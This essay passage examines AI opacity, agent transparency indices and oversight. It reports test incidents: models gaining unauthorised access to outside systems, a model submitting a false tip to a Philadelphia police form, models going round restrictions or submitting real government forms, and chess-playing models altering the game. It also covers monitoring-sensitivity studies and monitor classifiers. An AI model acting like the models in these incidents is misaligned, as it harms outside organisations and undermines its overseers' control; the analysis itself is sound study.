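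The low scores for training data are harder to dismiss. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for the resources used to build their models, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its model's abilities. This matters to anyone who relies on a success rate, because a model that was trained on the test questions may do much worse on new ones.

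IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose most of these things if it wants to. The training data of most large models are therefore opaque to the public in the sense Müller calls shallow, because somebody knows what the data contain or could find out. Full disclosure would still help less than it does for a face-recognition system, where a buyer can see which groups are missing. General-purpose models are trained on public websites, licensed material, records of earlier conversations and text written by other models. Few readers could tell from a list of these sources which gaps would affect their own work.

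Some companies do the reverse of what Robbins recommends. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their models' weights, so anyone can inspect the numbers that determine an answer. Yet the two companies scored only 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Published weights help researchers study how the models calculate, as far as anyone can make sense of it, but they do not supply Robbins's five facts, and people have to guess at much of the rest.

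### Thirty agents, 1,350 questions

Staufer and colleagues looked for similar information about agents. They started with 95 candidates and chose 30 that could pursue a loosely described goal, use a tool at least three times without help and change things on a computer. For each agent they tried to fill in 45 fields, using documents, websites and demonstrations available by the end of 2025. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four of them gave substantive comments.

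Eight of the fields for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and effects on society. Of those 240 entries, 135 were empty:

| Type of agent | Number | Empty safety entries |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

An empty entry means the researchers found nothing public. The company may have run tests and kept the results to itself, but customers can't rely on results they can't see. Only four of the products had a published safety assessment of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. This is a serious omission, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a company's payments.

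Another reason for the empty entries is the way the agents are built. Nearly all of them run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. One company trains the model, a second builds a product around it, and a business customer then writes the instructions and connects its own databases. Staufer and colleagues observe that the product's maker cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use it, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Robbins says the five facts must be known to "us", but for many agents no single organisation knows all five, because the companies involved do not share what they know.

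### When the steps are actions

Suppose that someone asks an agent to find a plumber and book a visit. The agent searches the web, reads reviews, opens a booking form, enters an address and sends it. If $r$ is the request, $a_t$ the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ whatever comes back from it, then

$$a_t = f(r,\, a_1, o_1,\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The mole classifier applies its rule $f$ once, whereas the agent applies its rule repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. With only 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are $20^{10}$ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. Nobody can go through them all in advance, as Robbins went through the four outcomes of an emergency call.

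The agent makes it harder to keep opacity inside the machine. The mole classifier's steps between input and output are multiplications, which cannot hurt anyone, but the agent's steps include messages to strangers. If only the final report ("your plumber is coming on Tuesday") counts as the output, the hidden process includes things done to other people. If every action counts as an output, the opacity is internal again, but people have to know everything the agent might do along the way. It is better to count every action, because the plumber receives the message even if it is called an intermediate step.

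Agents have one advantage over the mole classifier because people can read the records of their actions, though not their weights. But access to these records varies. Ten of the 30 agents in the index show users a detailed list of actions together with the model's written reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. A record of what an agent did also doesn't establish what led it to do so.

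Researchers can investigate that by changing the situation and checking whether the AI's behaviour changes, much as they did with ink on the skin. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that if an AI deletes fewer important messages when told that people are monitoring it, being monitored probably affects its decisions. The institute varied 12 such factors in 11 test settings, over more than 600,000 trials. If monitoring does affect an AI's decisions, its good behaviour in a monitored test is weak evidence of how it behaves when unmonitored.

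### Upsetting the board

Robbins thought it would be strange if AlphaGo, when losing, messed up the board instead of making a move. In 2025 the research organisation Palisade Research told language models to win against a strong chess engine and let them operate the computer running the game. Some altered the game instead of playing better chess.

By Robbins's standard, "win" is a careless definition of a function, but a better definition would not be enough by itself. AlphaGo can only output legal moves, so it cannot tamper with the board, however badly its purpose is worded. The models in Palisade's test could issue commands to a computer, so only a sentence in their instructions separated playing the game from changing it. The researchers could have ensured a fair game by accepting only moves from the models, but they would then have learned less about what the models do with more freedom,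 which was the purpose of the test.

### A simulation that wasn't one

Companies test agents in sandboxes, restricted computer environments meant to keep mistakes from affecting the outside world. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, according to the report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A set-up mistake had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and one of its testing partners.

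So the tests had a clearly stated boundary, but the statement was false, and the company relied on it. According to Anthropic, the tests ran without the monitoring that it normally applies to released models. That is reasonable in a sealed environment, since such tests are meant to reveal what a model can do without those safeguards, but this environment was not sealed, so little protection remained. A stated limit is therefore reliable only if someone has checked it recently. The models also reacted differently to the same failure. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that one unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Nobody could have predicted that difference from a description of the test.

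### The false tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes further cases on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most of these cases, a model that could not finish its task worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The case that attracted most attention occurred while Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. On July 18 the model filled in the form, claiming to have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page had not described a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model did not get past any restrictions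 to do this. Based on the record, Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The instructions quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things or sending anything destructive, but they did not forbid it to submit a form. Any list of forbidden actions fails when the model does something nobody thought to forbid. A list of permitted actions fails more safely. If the model had been able only to read pages and describe what it would do next, it could not have sent the tip, whatever it had inferred about its task.

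Even a complete list would not have covered every case. Mint describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. In a different test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. Filling in a form and pressing a button can be harmless on one page and wrong on another, so the model has to recognise which page it is on, just as Waymo's cars had to recognise a closed lane.

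The harm in these cases was small. The police department's software marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it, and Anthropic describes the impact of the October cases as minimal. The delay is more worrying. The model's action was on record all along, but nobody had read the record until Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* quotes the department as calling the delay "unacceptable".

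Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This boundary is easy to state and fairly easy to check. But customers will use the released models on the live internet, and tests without it will reveal less about what happens there.

### Giving a general model a narrow job

The obvious reply to Robbins is that a model doesn't have to be general where someone uses it. Suppose that an online shop connects a general-purpose model to its customers' emails. The shop can give the model more or less freedom:

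| What the model may do | A likely serious mistake | What the limit costs |
|---|---|---|
| Put each email in one of three folders | A complaint waits in the wrong folder | Staff still answer every email |
| Draft replies for staff to send | A tired employee sends a false promise | Staff must read every draft |
| Send replies itself | A customer relies on a false promise | It cannot settle anything that needs a payment |
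| Send replies, pay refunds and browse the web | Money goes to the wrong people, or strangers' websites receive messages | Almost nothing |

In the first row, the shop has turned a general-purpose model into something like the mole classifier. Its function is precise, it has three possible outputs, and the shop can measure its error rate on a few hundred emails. The inputs are still unlimited, because customers can write anything, including instructions to the model. This is tolerable under Robbins's trade-off rule, because the worst that can happen is that an email ends up in the wrong folder. The training data remain unknown, so the shop may not foresee that the model does badly on, say, emails in Welsh, but testing it on such emails would reveal the problem.

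The shop can also set limits on the more powerful versions, much like the valve on the painkiller pump. If its payment system rejects any refund above $50 and stops after 20 refunds a day, the shop can lose at most $1,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does.

Real products use limits of this kind, although not consistently. Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents includes HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates. These agents work mostly on the customer's own databases and tools, which limits their effects on outsiders, and permissions determine which tools each agent can use. By contrast, a user of Perplexity's browser, Comet, cannot easily intervene while it carries out a request, and the researchers found no published safety evaluation of it. Nine of the 30 agents had documented sandboxes, and four that could act by themselves had no documented way to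 stop them.

The narrowest limits rule out most of what people buy an agent to do. Someone who buys one wants it to deal with the plumber, the calendar and the invoice, including a problem with the invoice that nobody expected. Each permission removed to make the agent predictable also rules out some tasks it could have done. That loss is acceptable for sorting emails, but a researcher who wants an agent to explore an unfamiliar subject can't list in advance the websites it will need.

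### Asking a person first

Having a person allow or refuse each action an agent proposes seems to control the results without limiting the agent's freedom. HubSpot requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a database changes, can run without it. Other products require approval only before sensitive steps such as payments.

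Approval of everything is slow. If a task takes 200 actions and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one, the review takes 50 minutes, and the person might as well have done the task. Approval of a few actions is quick, but its value depends on choosing the right ones. Suppose that each action has a 0.1% chance of being unacceptable, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unacceptable action in the task is

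$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%.$$

A reviewer who checked all 200 actions and caught 80% of the bad ones would reduce the chance of at least one getting through to about 4%. If the reviewer checked only five payments, the chance would stay at about 18%. Those five checks are still worthwhile if payments can do far more damage than the other 195 actions, as they often can. But a designer who worried about payments and passwords would probably have let an agent submit a form on a police website if there was no fee.

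A second program can check more actions than a person can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for signs that a model is trying to leave a test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Early blocking matters because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But the classifier can only block what it detects, so users need to know how often it misses a dangerous action. The company also reports that it found no case in which a model broke out of its own sandbox software to reach outside resources, although models did use some configuration errors. This is modest evidence that limits built into the surrounding software hold better than limits stated in an instruction.

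### Can institutions do the knowing?

Other writers doubt that people can know enough about such systems and would trust institutions instead. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) proposes a three-stage framework called LoBOX. First, developers remove accidental opacity, which comes from poor documentation, confusing design or secrecy. Next, they limit the use of whatever remains opaque because of the model's complexity, and approximate the model's reasoning with methods such as SHAP. Finally, auditors, ethics boards and appeal procedures give the public grounds for trust that the model cannot provide. When an audit or a complaint reveals a problem, the process returns to an earlier stage.

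The second stage is close to envelopment. The third adds what Robbins leaves out, which is who checks that the envelope exists and whom an affected person can turn to. Herrera and Calderón compare this with vaccines, which people accept without understanding the biochemistry. The comparison is helpful but makes AI look better than it should, because regulators approve a particular vaccine after trials of that vaccine, whereas developers often update general-purpose models and customers attach new tools to them. An ethics board that doesn't know the training data or the agent's permissions has little to base its approval on. Its approval would identify who is responsible, which matters after an accident, but wouldn't make the agent's next action more predictable.

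The framework is also untested, and Herrera and Calderón illustrate it with imagined cases. Anthropic's response to the October incidents resembles the framework's return to an earlier stage, since the company found failures and tightened the limits. But Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, which shows how much this process depends on someone checking for failures.

Tshilidzi Marwala makes a more demanding proposal in United Nations University's *Rational Opacity*. He thinks it is no longer enough to judge AI by the accuracy and fairness of its results, and that oversight has to be part of the decision-making process. He asks for audits that regulators have the skills to carry out, meaningful explanations for the people affected, and clear law about who is responsible when an autonomous system goes wrong. His call for meaningful explanations is in tension with his claim that the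 reasoning of these systems cannot be meaningfully translated into human terms. An explanation could still show a person which changes would have led to a different decision, as Maria's table did. That works for a loan, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for an agent that has taken 200 steps.

Marwala also suggests using AI to scrutinise AI, and some evidence supports this. When Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the six companies that did not submit their own, they also gave the same task to an AI agent. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators the agent found information that the human team had missed, and for eight it missed information that the team had found. It also returned irrelevant material that only an expert could recognise as irrelevant. Automated monitors could similarly read millions of records of agents' actions that no person will open. This would make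 the first search much cheaper, but people would still have to judge the results.

All of this depends on institutions being able to get the facts. Only 30% of the companies that the transparency researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The European Union now has legal powers to request information, and the summer's incidents are the first serious test of them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Commission's AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, then sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

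Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4, 2026 that the European Commission was planning formal proceedings, perhaps that month or in January. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on December 6.

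Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these tests. The Act exempts some research, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory. It is much harder to justify for a test that reaches other organisations' computers, because those organisations never agreed to take part and could not have known what was coming.
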